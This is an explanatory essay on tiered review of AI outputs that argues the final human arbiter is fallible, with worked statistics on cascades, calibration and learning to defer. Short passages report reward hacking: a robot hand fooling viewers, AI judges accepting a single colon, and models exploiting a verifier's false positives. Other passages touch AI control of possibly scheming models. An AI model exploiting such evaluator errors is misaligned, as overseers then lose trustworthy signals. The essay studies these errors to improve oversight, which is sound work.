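# Treating the final arbiter in AI oversight as infallible: what it costs and how its errors can be handled

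## How tiered review works and who has the last word

Tiered review checks an AI system's work with a sequence of evaluators, called tiers, with the cheapest first and the most trusted last. Developers use it to train and score models, and companies use it to supervise systems already in use. A common arrangement has three tiers: a short program that compares an output with an answer key, a second AI model that judges the output, and a human expert. If a tier's verdict is uncertain, or it flags a case as suspect, the case goes to the next tier. This is called escalation. The last tier is the final arbiter, and nobody reviews its verdict.

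Tiered review is cheap because most cases never reach the expert. But developers still need to know how good the cheaper tiers are, and the obvious way to find out is to score them against the expert's verdict. That verdict becomes the reference label, the standard for every other evaluator, whether or not it is true. Developers can then easily start treating the expert as an oracle, an evaluator that is always right.

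### One answer, three tiers

Suppose a model in training answers a probability question with "0.5" and shows its working. The answer key has "1/2". The first tier, a string-matching program, rejects the answer because the characters differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, uses the same pair of numbers to show how an automatic check can fail. The developers want a second look at rejected answers, so the case goes to a model judge. The judge treats the two numbers as equal but assigns only a 40 per cent probability to the working being sound. The developers let it rule only when it assigns at least 80 per cent to either verdict, so it abstains, meaning it gives no verdict. The share of cases on which an evaluator does give a verdict is its coverage. The case then goes to the expert, who reads the working for two minutes and ticks "correct".

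The system then adds the question and answer to its dataset, usually with a plain "correct" label, though it could use a soft label, such as a 0.9 probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the expert missed a bad step, and the answer was right only because two mistakes in the working cancelled out. Whether the approval was an error depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted valid reasoning as well as the right number, Gupta and Joshi would count it as a wrong acceptance, but the dataset would not mark it as one. The next round of training and tuning would then reward the bad working and treat the judge's uncertainty about the answer as an error.

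Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a system of this shape for general and medical questions, though its tiers answer the question themselves instead of grading someone else's answer. A small language model goes first. The system estimates the probability that its answer is correct, for instance by asking a model whether the answer is right and comparing the weight it puts on "yes" and on "no", and then adjusts that raw score using 100 calibration examples. Low confidence sends the question to a larger model, and high uncertainty sends it to a human expert. Each time this happens, the system receives a response *y*\* to the question *x* and enlarges its dataset:

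D(t) = D(t−1) ∪ {(x, y\*)}

Fanconi and van der Schaar first treat the expert's answer, *y*\*, as one more opinion, though the best available, and then call it a "ground truth response". The system uses the growing dataset to reset the thresholds that decide which later questions to escalate. They also assume that every response is either correct or incorrect, with no ambiguity.

The same thing happens when developers test AI evaluators. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI judges built to reproduce a "gold set" of expert labels. The developers hold the written standards fixed and revise only the judge, until its agreement with the experts stops improving or matches the experts' agreement with one another. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compares AI graders of mathematical solutions with human graders. A pipeline of preparatory summaries raised the models' agreement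 with the human verdict from 54.2 to 63.3 per cent on solutions written as code, but had no effect on agreement for proofs in ordinary language. Without the pipeline, the models were "too strict" on 13.9 per cent of solutions. Strictness was measured against the human verdict, so this figure would include any case where a model found a real gap that the human had missed.

### Four settings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of tiered review. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. People compare outputs and mark which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to predict those preferences, so that it can score outputs in a person's place. Finally, they train the AI system itself, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward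 model scores highly. The reward model does nearly all the scoring, but it is fitted only to the human comparisons, so the people who made them are the final arbiters. Where a task has an answer key or a set of tests, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, meaning any program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output during training.

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, discuss it alongside consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. They point out that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgment. Their own formal model allows the human checker to make mistakes.

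AI control studies how to use models that might be working against their developers. Researchers in the field commonly treat limited human review as correct. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that the safety case's human-oversight baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated".

Human escalation covers systems already in use, where a person approves each decision, steps in on exceptions, or sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", and notes that every legal regime it covers relies on human oversight as a safeguard, including the European Union's AI Act (Article 14). Some technical work on escalation allows for a fallible expert. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), an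 algorithm learns which of several experts to consult. Each expert is simulated from real people's labels for small photographs. The algorithm penalizes an expert for every mismatch with the label stored in the dataset, which it treats as correct.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) allows that human oversight may need further layers of human oversight above it, and places the whole system among managers, regulators and government. But adding a reviewer above the others gives the final decision to someone else, who may also be wrong.

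### Kinds of error

An evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs can err by accepting a wrong one (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). The table shows results for a hypothetical evaluator on 200 outputs, half of them correct.

| | Output is right (100) | Output is wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | 90 true positives | 20 false positives |
| **Evaluator rejects** | 10 false negatives | 80 true negatives |

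Youden's J sums this up in one number, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which here is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. It also equals 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses it to describe how noisy a verifier is. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that accepts everything, even when 95 per cent of the outputs are right and the evaluator is therefore 95 per cent accurate.

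J also has a direct meaning for training. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, wrong outputs in the table earn 0.20 on average and right ones earn 0.90. The gap between them is J, and when errors depend on nothing but whether the output is right, that gap is the whole of the signal that favours right outputs over wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi write it as an equation, with *r*\* for the reward the designer intends (1 or 0) and FPR for the false-positive rate:

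average reward = FPR + J × r\*

All of this assumes that somebody knows which column an output belongs in. In practice, outputs are sorted by their reference labels. If those labels are the final arbiter's own verdicts, the arbiter scores a J of exactly 1, because its verdicts are being compared with themselves. Suppose the arbiter errs on 10 of the 100 right outputs and 10 of the 100 wrong ones. A flawless model judge would agree with it on 180 of the 200 cases and score a J of 0.80, while a judge that copied every one of the arbiter's mistakes would score 1.

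The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. An error is random if it is equally likely in every case with the same true answer, as when a reviewer's finger slips on one case in twenty regardless of content. An error is systematic if it recurs on cases that share some feature. For example, the string-matching program above rejects "0.5" every time the key holds "1/2". A model in training can learn a systematic error because its outputs can have the feature or lack it. A wrong acceptance that the model can learn to trigger is an exploitable false positive. Gupta and Joshi mention AI judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

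People make systematic errors too. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because that looked the same to the viewers as reaching for it. Every viewer saw the images from the same angle, so a second viewer would not have helped.

A lower tier's errors can also carry over to higher tiers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate. They anchored on it, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. A final arbiter who sees the lower tier's verdict first may repeat it instead of judging the case independently.

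### Final and correct

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a U.S. Supreme Court case about how far federal courts should re-examine state prisoners' convictions, Justice Robert Jackson observed that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some percentage of the decisions. He attributed this to differences in outlook between judges on different courts, and said a reversal does not prove that the higher court's decision was more just. He wrote that the Supreme Court's finality did not come from being right: "we are infallible only because we are final." If there were a "super-Supreme Court", he thought, it would overturn a substantial share of the Supreme Court's reversals.

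Jackson's point applies almost unchanged to tiered review. When an expert overturns 15 per cent of a model judge's verdicts, that figure is the rate at which the two disagree. It is the judge's error rate only if we assume the expert was right each time.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a game that the players score for themselves, then adds an official scorer whose rulings nobody can challenge. These rulings settle the score for the purposes of the game, but the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. An honest scorer can make mistakes, and a drunk one can record a run when the batsman never moved. The game can allow appeals, but these must end with another fallible human being, so Hart describes the rulings as "though final, not infallible".

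Hart contrasts this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. It makes no sense to ask whether a ruling in this game was mistaken, because there is no standard it could fail to meet. A player who announces the score can only be predicting what the scorer will choose, whereas in the ordinary game the player would be applying the scoring rule unofficially.

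That last difference matters for AI judges. A judge tuned purely for agreement with an expert's labels is rewarded for predicting the expert's rulings, whatever rubric its prompt contains. Predicting those rulings gives the same result as applying the rubric, except in cases the expert gets wrong. Hart adds that a game survives occasional bad rulings, but that if they become frequent and the players accept them, the players are no longer playing cricket.

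### When the verdict defines what is correct

Treating the last verdict as infallible is defensible for some tasks that really are scorer's discretion, where the verdict itself settles what is correct. Suppose a woman asks a model for two wallpaper designs for her own phone and picks the blue one. Asking for her error rate as arbiter would misunderstand the task, because she only wanted a design she likes, and there is no further fact about which one is correct. A reward model that predicts her picks has nothing more to learn.

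The defence also applies to some cases beyond wallpaper. Written standards leave some cases open, and somebody has to decide them. Hart says legal rules have a core of settled meaning and an "open texture" at the edges, where an official must choose. Shiner, in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, stresses that Hart never denies that judges have discretion, only that they have enough of it to turn judging into scorer's discretion. An editor who applies a house style is in much the same position. If the style guide doesn't cover a new word, the editor's ruling can settle the matter and become part of the style. But an editor who allows an exclamation mark in a headline when the guide bans them has made a mistake.

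For most of the work that developers now give to AI systems, the arbiter could clearly learn something that would make them withdraw a verdict as mistaken. Code that crashes on an empty list still crashes after a reviewer approves it, and a proof with a gap is still incomplete. Proof assistants such as Lean take over part of the reviewer's job by checking each step mechanically, but Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person who judges whether that statement expresses the intended problem can still misread it. Similarly, an expert's approval doesn't make a false claim true or a wrong drug dose safe.

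Even on matters of taste, a person can be wrong when judging for someone else. Most RLHF evaluators choose on behalf of users they will never meet. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. These evaluators' preferences are as good as anyone's, but they can be inaccurate evidence of what a user in Oslo would like.

The remaining case is a person's own considered view, the judgment they would reach with more time and better information. People misjudge what they want and approve things in a hurry, so their verdicts can be wrong even though, as with taste, nobody else has the authority to overrule them. Casper and colleagues distinguish a person's desires, which a reward function describes, from their feedback, which depends on those desires, the example shown and noise. They warn that a model trained on approval can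 exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate well, for example by sounding confident when it is wrong. A user may approve such an answer in the evening and withdraw the approval the next morning after looking the matter up, when the original approval is already in the dataset.

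## Where the formulas assume the final verdict is correct

Many methods for tiered review model the lower tiers' errors in detail but assume the final verdict is correct, usually in a definition or a footnote. How much harm this assumption does depends on the formula, and a few lines of arithmetic are sometimes enough to work it out.

### Cascaded Selective Evaluation

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced Cascaded Selective Evaluation, in which model judges compare two responses to a query and try to pick the one people would prefer. Cheap judges settle the comparisons they are confident about, and the rest go to more expensive judges.

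The method needs a measure of the judge's confidence, but the obvious one, the probability the model assigns to its own choice, is unreliable. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with pairs of short summaries. The probabilities it assigned differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 20 percentage points on average, and were mostly too high.

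Their alternative is called simulated annotators. They take a few past choices made by one real person, put them in the prompt, and ask the model to predict that person's verdict on the new pair. They repeat this for several people and average the probabilities:

confidence(x) = the larger, over the two options *y*, of (1/N) × Σ p(y | x, examples from annotator j)

Suppose five prompts, each with a different person's examples, give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The judge picks A with a confidence of 0.70, the average. On TL;DR, with five people and five examples from each, this method cut the average miss from about 20 points to about 4. But when Jung and colleagues assigned the example labels at random, the miss still fell to about 8 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over several prompts, and less from imitating anyone's preferences.

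Jung and colleagues next choose a threshold, λ, using 500 comparisons that people have already labelled. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least λ. For a given λ, they keep the comparisons that meet the threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with the human label. Since a low count might be luck, they compute an upper bound, which is the highest true disagreement rate at which a count that low would still occur with probability δ. They start with λ near 1 and lower it for as long as the bound stays below the permitted disagreement rate, α.

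For example, let α and δ both be 10 per cent, and suppose 100 comparisons clear the threshold. Up to five disagreements are acceptable, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10 per cent would have five or fewer only about 6 per cent of the time. Six are too many, because the same judge would have six or fewer about 12 per cent of the time.

The last step is to chain the judges together. Mistral-7B, a small model, goes first. If its confidence falls short, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then to GPT-4-turbo, and if that falls short too, the system abstains. Each judge has its own threshold, which Jung and colleagues set using only the comparisons that the earlier judges passed on. They also divide δ equally among the judges. With three judges, the example above would allow four disagreements instead of five. The chances that any one judge breaks its limit then add up to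 at most δ, and the system's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data:

P(system's verdict = human verdict, given that the system gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

The table shows results on TL;DR with a 90 per cent agreement target, over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

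| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo judges when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo with a calibrated threshold but no upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascaded Selective Evaluation | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method works as a statistical way to secure agreement. With δ at 10 per cent, the guarantee should hold in at least 90 per cent of runs, and it held in 90.8 per cent. The two cheaper models also gave more than half of the verdicts.

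Later papers have improved the confidence measure. The threshold search assumes that higher confidence means less disagreement with people. Jin, Tao and colleagues found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) that this assumption can fail even with simulated annotators. They train a small network to rank cases by how likely the judge is to agree with the human label. Li, Zhou and colleagues found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) that the problem grows with the number of responses to choose from. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge on TL;DR, the share of confidence thresholds in the wrong order rose from 14 per cent with five candidates to 34 per cent with twenty. Their system first draws up a shortlist and then picks from it.

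Neither paper changes the standard the judge has to agree with. Li and colleagues call the response the human preferred the "true label" and describe part of their result as a "correctness guarantee".

### What 90 per cent agreement is worth

Jung and colleagues word their guarantee more carefully, promising only "human agreement". A footnote defines the human verdict as the label most annotators chose. Two of their three datasets, Chatbot Arena and Auto-J, have only one annotation per comparison, so for those datasets the guarantee is of agreement with one person's choice.

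This is the right target for someone who only wants to know which response people like. But people also use such comparisons to find out which response is more accurate, and Jung and colleagues told their annotators to consider truthfulness. One comparison in their appendix is between two answers to the question of who "Nicola Tesla" was. The first is "A great electrical engineer", and the second is a paragraph that calls Tesla "she" and credits her with discovering alternating current. Every annotator and Mistral-7B preferred the paragraph, so the method scores this as a success. Perhaps the annotators valued the detail more than they minded the mistakes. Still, a stricter α would not help a developer who wanted the accurate answer to be chosen.

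Suppose there is a fact about which response is better, and the human majority picks the better one in 85 of every 100 comparisons that the system judges. The system agrees with the majority on 90 and departs from it on 10. As there are only two options, a departure from a wrong majority is a correct verdict, and a departure from a right majority is a mistake. How often the system is right depends on where the ten departures fall:

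- If all ten fall where the majority was right, the system is right on 75 comparisons.
- If all ten fall among the majority's 15 mistakes, it is right on 95.
- If the system departs at the same rate whether the majority is right or wrong, it is right on 78: 76.5 where it agrees with a right majority, and 1.5 where it departs from a wrong one.

So "90 per cent agreement" is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent. If departures from the majority are independent of the majority's mistakes, the expected accuracy is 78 per cent.

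That does not mean the system and the majority make their mistakes independently. If they did, even a perfect system would agree with this majority only 85 per cent of the time, and any mistakes the system made would lower that figure. To reach 90 per cent, the system has to repeat at least five of the majority's 15 mistakes. A developer who sets the agreement target above the arbiter's accuracy is unintentionally asking for a system that repeats some of the arbiter's errors.

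The 85 per cent is an illustration, and the real figure may well be higher on the cases the system judges. Jung and colleagues collected three to five annotations for each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 90.2 per cent of annotators sided with the majority where the system gave a verdict, against 81.5 per cent where it abstained. The system therefore tends to abstain on cases that people dispute. But people can agree and still be wrong, as the Tesla example suggests.

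### Correcting a judge's score against a human

Developers often want to know what share of a model's answers are correct. The easy way to estimate this is to report the share that a model judge marks as correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticizes most pipelines for either taking the judge's output as ground truth or patching it with heuristics.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, offer something better, based on a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails). If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge's pass rate should be:

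raw pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, so the estimate is very unstable when J is near 0. Lee and colleagues use a running example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of a model's answers are correct, this judge passes 60 per cent of all the answers, and the correction brings that figure back to 50 per cent.

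All this depends on knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set that both the judge and a human have marked. In a footnote, they say they "treat human evaluation as the ground truth" and assume that annotators either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. They list this as a limitation and leave human disagreement to future work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise assumes that the human label "represents the latent truth".

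Now suppose the judge is more accurate than the human. Let 60 per cent of the answers be correct. The judge marks 95 per cent of answers correctly and the human 85 per cent. Each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent. The judge passes 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59 of the answers, which is one percentage point too low. The table shows the expected calibration data for 10,000 answers.

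| | Human passes (5,700) | Human fails (4,300) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes (5,900)** | 4,875 | 1,025 |
| **Judge fails (4,100)** | 825 | 3,275 |

Measured against the human, the judge's sensitivity is 4,875 / 5,700 = 0.855 and its specificity is 3,275 / 4,300 = 0.762. Both are really 0.95. The correction then gives:

θ = (0.59 + 0.762 − 1) / (0.855 + 0.762 − 1) = 0.57

This is the human's own pass rate, 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57. The correction has tripled the estimate's error, from one percentage point to three. The algebra is right, but the method reproduces the pass rate of whoever supplied the reference labels. When errors are symmetric, as here, the raw score is off by the judge's error rate times (1 − 2θ), and the corrected score by the human's error rate times (1 − 2θ). So the correction helps if the human makes fewer mistakes than the judge and does harm if the human makes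 more. It was safe to assume that the human made fewer when judges were much weaker than experts, but that assumption now needs checking for each task.

More data would not reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval, which accounts for the limited number of answers that the judge and the human have marked. In this example, with 200 calibration answers and unlimited judge verdicts, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.66, which includes the true value. With 10,000 calibration answers, it narrows to about 0.56 to 0.58 and excludes the true value.

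The human's mistakes also remove one of the method's advantages. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the test set has a different share of correct answers from the calibration set, as long as the judge treats right and wrong answers the same way in both. That holds if the human's verdicts are correct. But the judge's apparent sensitivity is the share of *human-approved* answers that it passes. This depends on how many of those approvals were mistakes, which changes with the mix of answers. Suppose a developer applies the calibration figures above to a better model that gets 80 per cent of its answers right. The judge passes 77 per cent of the model's answers. The correction raises this to 86 per cent, compared with a true rate of 80 per cent and a human pass rate of 71 per cent.

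Lee and colleagues test their method on real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error in the estimated win rates of six models close to zero. The test treated the users' votes as the truth, so it could not have detected mistakes in them. That is reasonable for a win rate, which is a share of votes, but it would not be for the share of proofs that are valid.

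If the human's error rates are known, the estimate can be corrected by applying the same formula a second time, with the human in place of the judge: (0.57 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.60. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) includes an extension of this kind for imperfect human labels. It assumes that the human's error rates are known and that the human and the judge err independently, given the true answer. Finding those rates without an answer key is a separate problem.

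Choi and colleagues also ask whether a judge is worth calibrating, since a developer could use the same human labels to mark the model's answers directly. They derive the ratio of the number of human labels needed for direct marking to the number needed to calibrate the judge to the same precision, assuming judge verdicts are free. The judge saves labels when this ratio is above 1. They tested 56 pairs of a model and a judge on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, and the ratio was above 1 for only six pairs.

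In the example above, the judge's true error rates give a ratio of about 4.1, so using the judge would save three quarters of the labels. Measuring its error rates against a human who is right 85 per cent of the time gives a ratio of about 0.6. A developer who trusted the human labels would conclude that the judge was not worth using, even though it makes a third as many mistakes as the human.

### The missing term in a cascade

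Suppose a cascade handles 1,000 cases. The lower tiers settle 800 of them with a 5 per cent error rate, which makes 40 mistakes, and send the other 200 to an expert. If the expert is always right, the total error rate is 4 per cent. If the expert errs on 20 per cent of the escalated cases, that adds another 40 mistakes, so the total error rate is 8 per cent and half of the mistakes are the expert's.

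Because escalation selects the hard cases, an error rate of 20 per cent is plausible even for an expert. The expert's average accuracy on ordinary work can be a poor guide to their accuracy on these cases.

Some systems leave the second 40 mistakes out of the calculation. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade of two language models and a human expert chooses its escalation thresholds to minimize this quantity, in which "abstention" means handing the case to the human:

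risk = P(error and no abstention) + λc × expected computing cost + λa × P(abstention)

The first term counts a mistake only if a model made it. A case that goes to the expert adds a fixed λa, whether the expert is right or wrong. Fanconi and van der Schaar use expert feedback to adjust the thresholds, but this can't correct the omission because they treat the feedback as the truth.

This can move the thresholds in the wrong direction. Suppose the lower tiers are least sure about 100 of the cases they now settle, and get 15 of them wrong. The developers lower the threshold for escalation and send these cases to the expert too, who again gets 20 per cent of them wrong.

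| | Mistakes by the lower tiers | Mistakes by the expert | Error that the formula counts | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases escalated | 40 | 40 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 300 cases escalated | 25 | 60 | 2.5% | 8.5% |

The formula counts over a third fewer mistakes, even though the system gets slightly worse. If λa were 0.10, the change would score better under the formula, because it would remove 15 counted mistakes and add a penalty equal to ten mistakes.

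Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, go further and call the top tier an oracle. Their system divides the moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs, among a grid of 4,096 small agents. Each agent queries a small language model about its local task. A scoring rule then combines the model's confidence with the agent's track record, its number of attempts and the difficulty of its position. If the score is too low, the case goes to "the Oracle", the large language model DeepSeek, whose verdict overwrites the agent's state with success or failure. According to Kar and Kumar, escalating only the hard cases saves computation "while still guaranteeing correctness".

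The equations don't support that guarantee. The Oracle's verdict is either 0 or 1, with no term for the probability that it is wrong. An approval can also raise the agent's competence score, which makes the agent less likely to escalate next time. A wrong approval from DeepSeek would therefore reduce scrutiny of the agent that benefited from it. A language model is an odd choice for this role, since the puzzle's rules are simple enough for a short program to check every move with certainty.

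### Learning to defer

One branch of machine learning has modelled the expert's mistakes for years. It grew out of "rejection learning", in which a model may decline to answer and pays a fixed penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that somebody still has to decide the rejected cases, and that this person may be biased or inconsistent. In their version, which they called learning to defer, the fixed penalty gives way to the expert's actual loss on the case:

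- Rejection learning: the model's loss if it answers, or a constant if it passes.
- Learning to defer: the model's loss if it answers, or the expert's loss if it passes.

Madras and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case, and give an oracle as an example. An expert who errs on exactly 20 per cent of every kind of case would also qualify. This is a partial defence of formulas with a fixed penalty, such as Fanconi and van der Schaar's, because a developer could add the expert's error rate to λa. In the example above, a λa of at least 0.20 would have kept the extra 100 cases with the lower tiers. But the developer would have to know the error rate, and the defence fails if the expert is better at some cases than at others.

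Madras and colleagues give a medical example of such variation. A model for detecting melanoma learns to pass cases of a rare, unpigmented form to a doctor because it is bad at spotting them. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should pass cases more often than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turn this into an exact rule. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer to case *x*, *m* the expert's answer and *y* the truth. The system's error is:

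P(the model answers and h(x) ≠ y) + P(the model defers and m ≠ y)

The second term is the one that the cascade formula lacks. To minimize the total, the model should defer exactly when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's:

defer if max over y of P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

For the 100 doubtful cases above, the model is right 85 per cent of the time and the expert 80 per cent, so the model should decide them itself. If the expert's time costs money, Mozannar and Sontag's formula can include a charge for each query. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if not) + β, where α is the penalty for the expert's mistake and β is the fee for the query.

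Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the deferral rule afterwards. A simple model can't do well on every case, so it should concentrate on those the expert gets wrong. Their training method rewards deferring only on examples the expert answered correctly. Where the expert was wrong, the model can reduce its loss only by learning the right answer.

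To do this, the method needs the case, the expert's answer and the true answer for every training example. The expert's answers are expensive but obtainable, and Madras and colleagues suggest pooling them from many people. But they found real decision data so hard to obtain and evaluate that they simulated their decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag used image, text and chest X-ray datasets, with simulated experts for the X-rays. In each case, a stored label served as the truth.

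A developer with a final arbiter usually has the case and the arbiter's answer, m, but no separate true answer. If the developer also uses m as the true answer, the expert's error term becomes P(the model defers and m ≠ m), which is zero. The method was designed for fallible experts, but it now treats the expert as right with probability 1 and defers every case unless there is a penalty for each query.

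To avoid this, the developer has to get the true answer from somewhere other than the arbiter. A biopsy can show whether a doctor was right about a mole, and a crash can show that a reviewer was wrong about a program. For an essay or a long research report, such evidence may never arrive, so the developer has to estimate the arbiter's error rate less directly.

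## How often the final human verdict is wrong

The calculations above depend on how often the person with the last word is wrong, and no general figure exists for that. Researchers have published many related rates, but most compare one person's verdict with another person's or with a model's prediction. Only a few compare a verdict with what later turned out to be true.

### Preference labels

MT-Bench is a benchmark in which people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one or call a tie. It contains about 5,000 human judgments, and people agree with one another about 80 per cent of the time, as Corrada-Emmanuel reports in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025).

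If two people disagree on 20 per cent of comparisons, their average error rate could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, assuming each comparison has two options and one right answer. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, which adds 10 points to their average error rate. On the other 80 per cent of comparisons, they could both be right or both be wrong, which adds between 0 and 80 points. An error rate near 90 per cent is implausible, but the agreement figure alone can't rule it out.

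Corrada-Emmanuel also checks how often GPT-4 and the benchmark's own authors agreed with the majority of human experts, using 25 comparisons on which at least two experts had voted. The authors agreed with the majority on 15 comparisons, and GPT-4 did on 14. Six of the authors' ten mismatches were on comparisons that the experts had called ties. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some disagreement is about how large a difference must be to count.

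In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing some of the human labels improved training. They used two public datasets: HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training examples of preferences between assistant replies, and TL;DR, the summary dataset described earlier. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it to score the same comparisons. In 25 per cent of HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of TL;DR, it gave the response the human had rejected the higher score. They flipped those labels, trained one model on the original set and another on the set with the flips, and measured how often each beat a model with no preference training.

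| Labels used for training | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they made wrong. If so, more than half of the flipped labels were originally wrong, and the human error rate was above 12.5 per cent on HH-RLHF and above 10 per cent on TL;DR.

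Two problems weaken this evidence. With about 4,000 test cases per dataset, the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could easily be chance. The gain on HH-RLHF is too large for that, but the winners were picked by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted to give the ranking that most humans would give. A reward model trained on everybody's labels learns the dominant pattern in them, so flipping the exceptions replaces minority choices with majority ones. That should improve results with a judge prompted to predict the majority view, whether the minority labels were mistakes or reflected different preferences.

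Xu and colleagues then used the flipped labels as the ground truth for all their experiments. Their method beats a baseline called "Human" while using 6 to 7 per cent of the human annotations, but that baseline was trained on labels that a reward model had edited.

### Answer keys

People write answer keys, and audits keep finding mistakes in them. This is true even though a key should be more reliable than a preference label, since most of its questions have a right answer. Gupta and Joshi collect several examples. About 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, are wrong. About 20 per cent of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, in which people judged individual steps of mathematical solutions. In a sample from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, 62 per cent of the items had annotation errors.

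An audit's verdict can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit on MBPP, another set of programming exercises, in which about 15 per cent of a model's programs passed the original tests but failed a larger set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so treating the larger set as the truth would have given about twice the real number of wrong acceptances.

Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, have produced different estimates of how often its answer key is wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers later had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 18 per cent.

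Such high rates can arise even when the experts who wrote the questions were careful. The makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which favours questions with wrong keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. It fails 190 of the 950 questions with a correct key. It also fails nearly all of the other 50, because it passes those only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. The filter keeps about 240 questions, of which about 21 per cent have a wrong key, compared with 5 per cent of those submitted.

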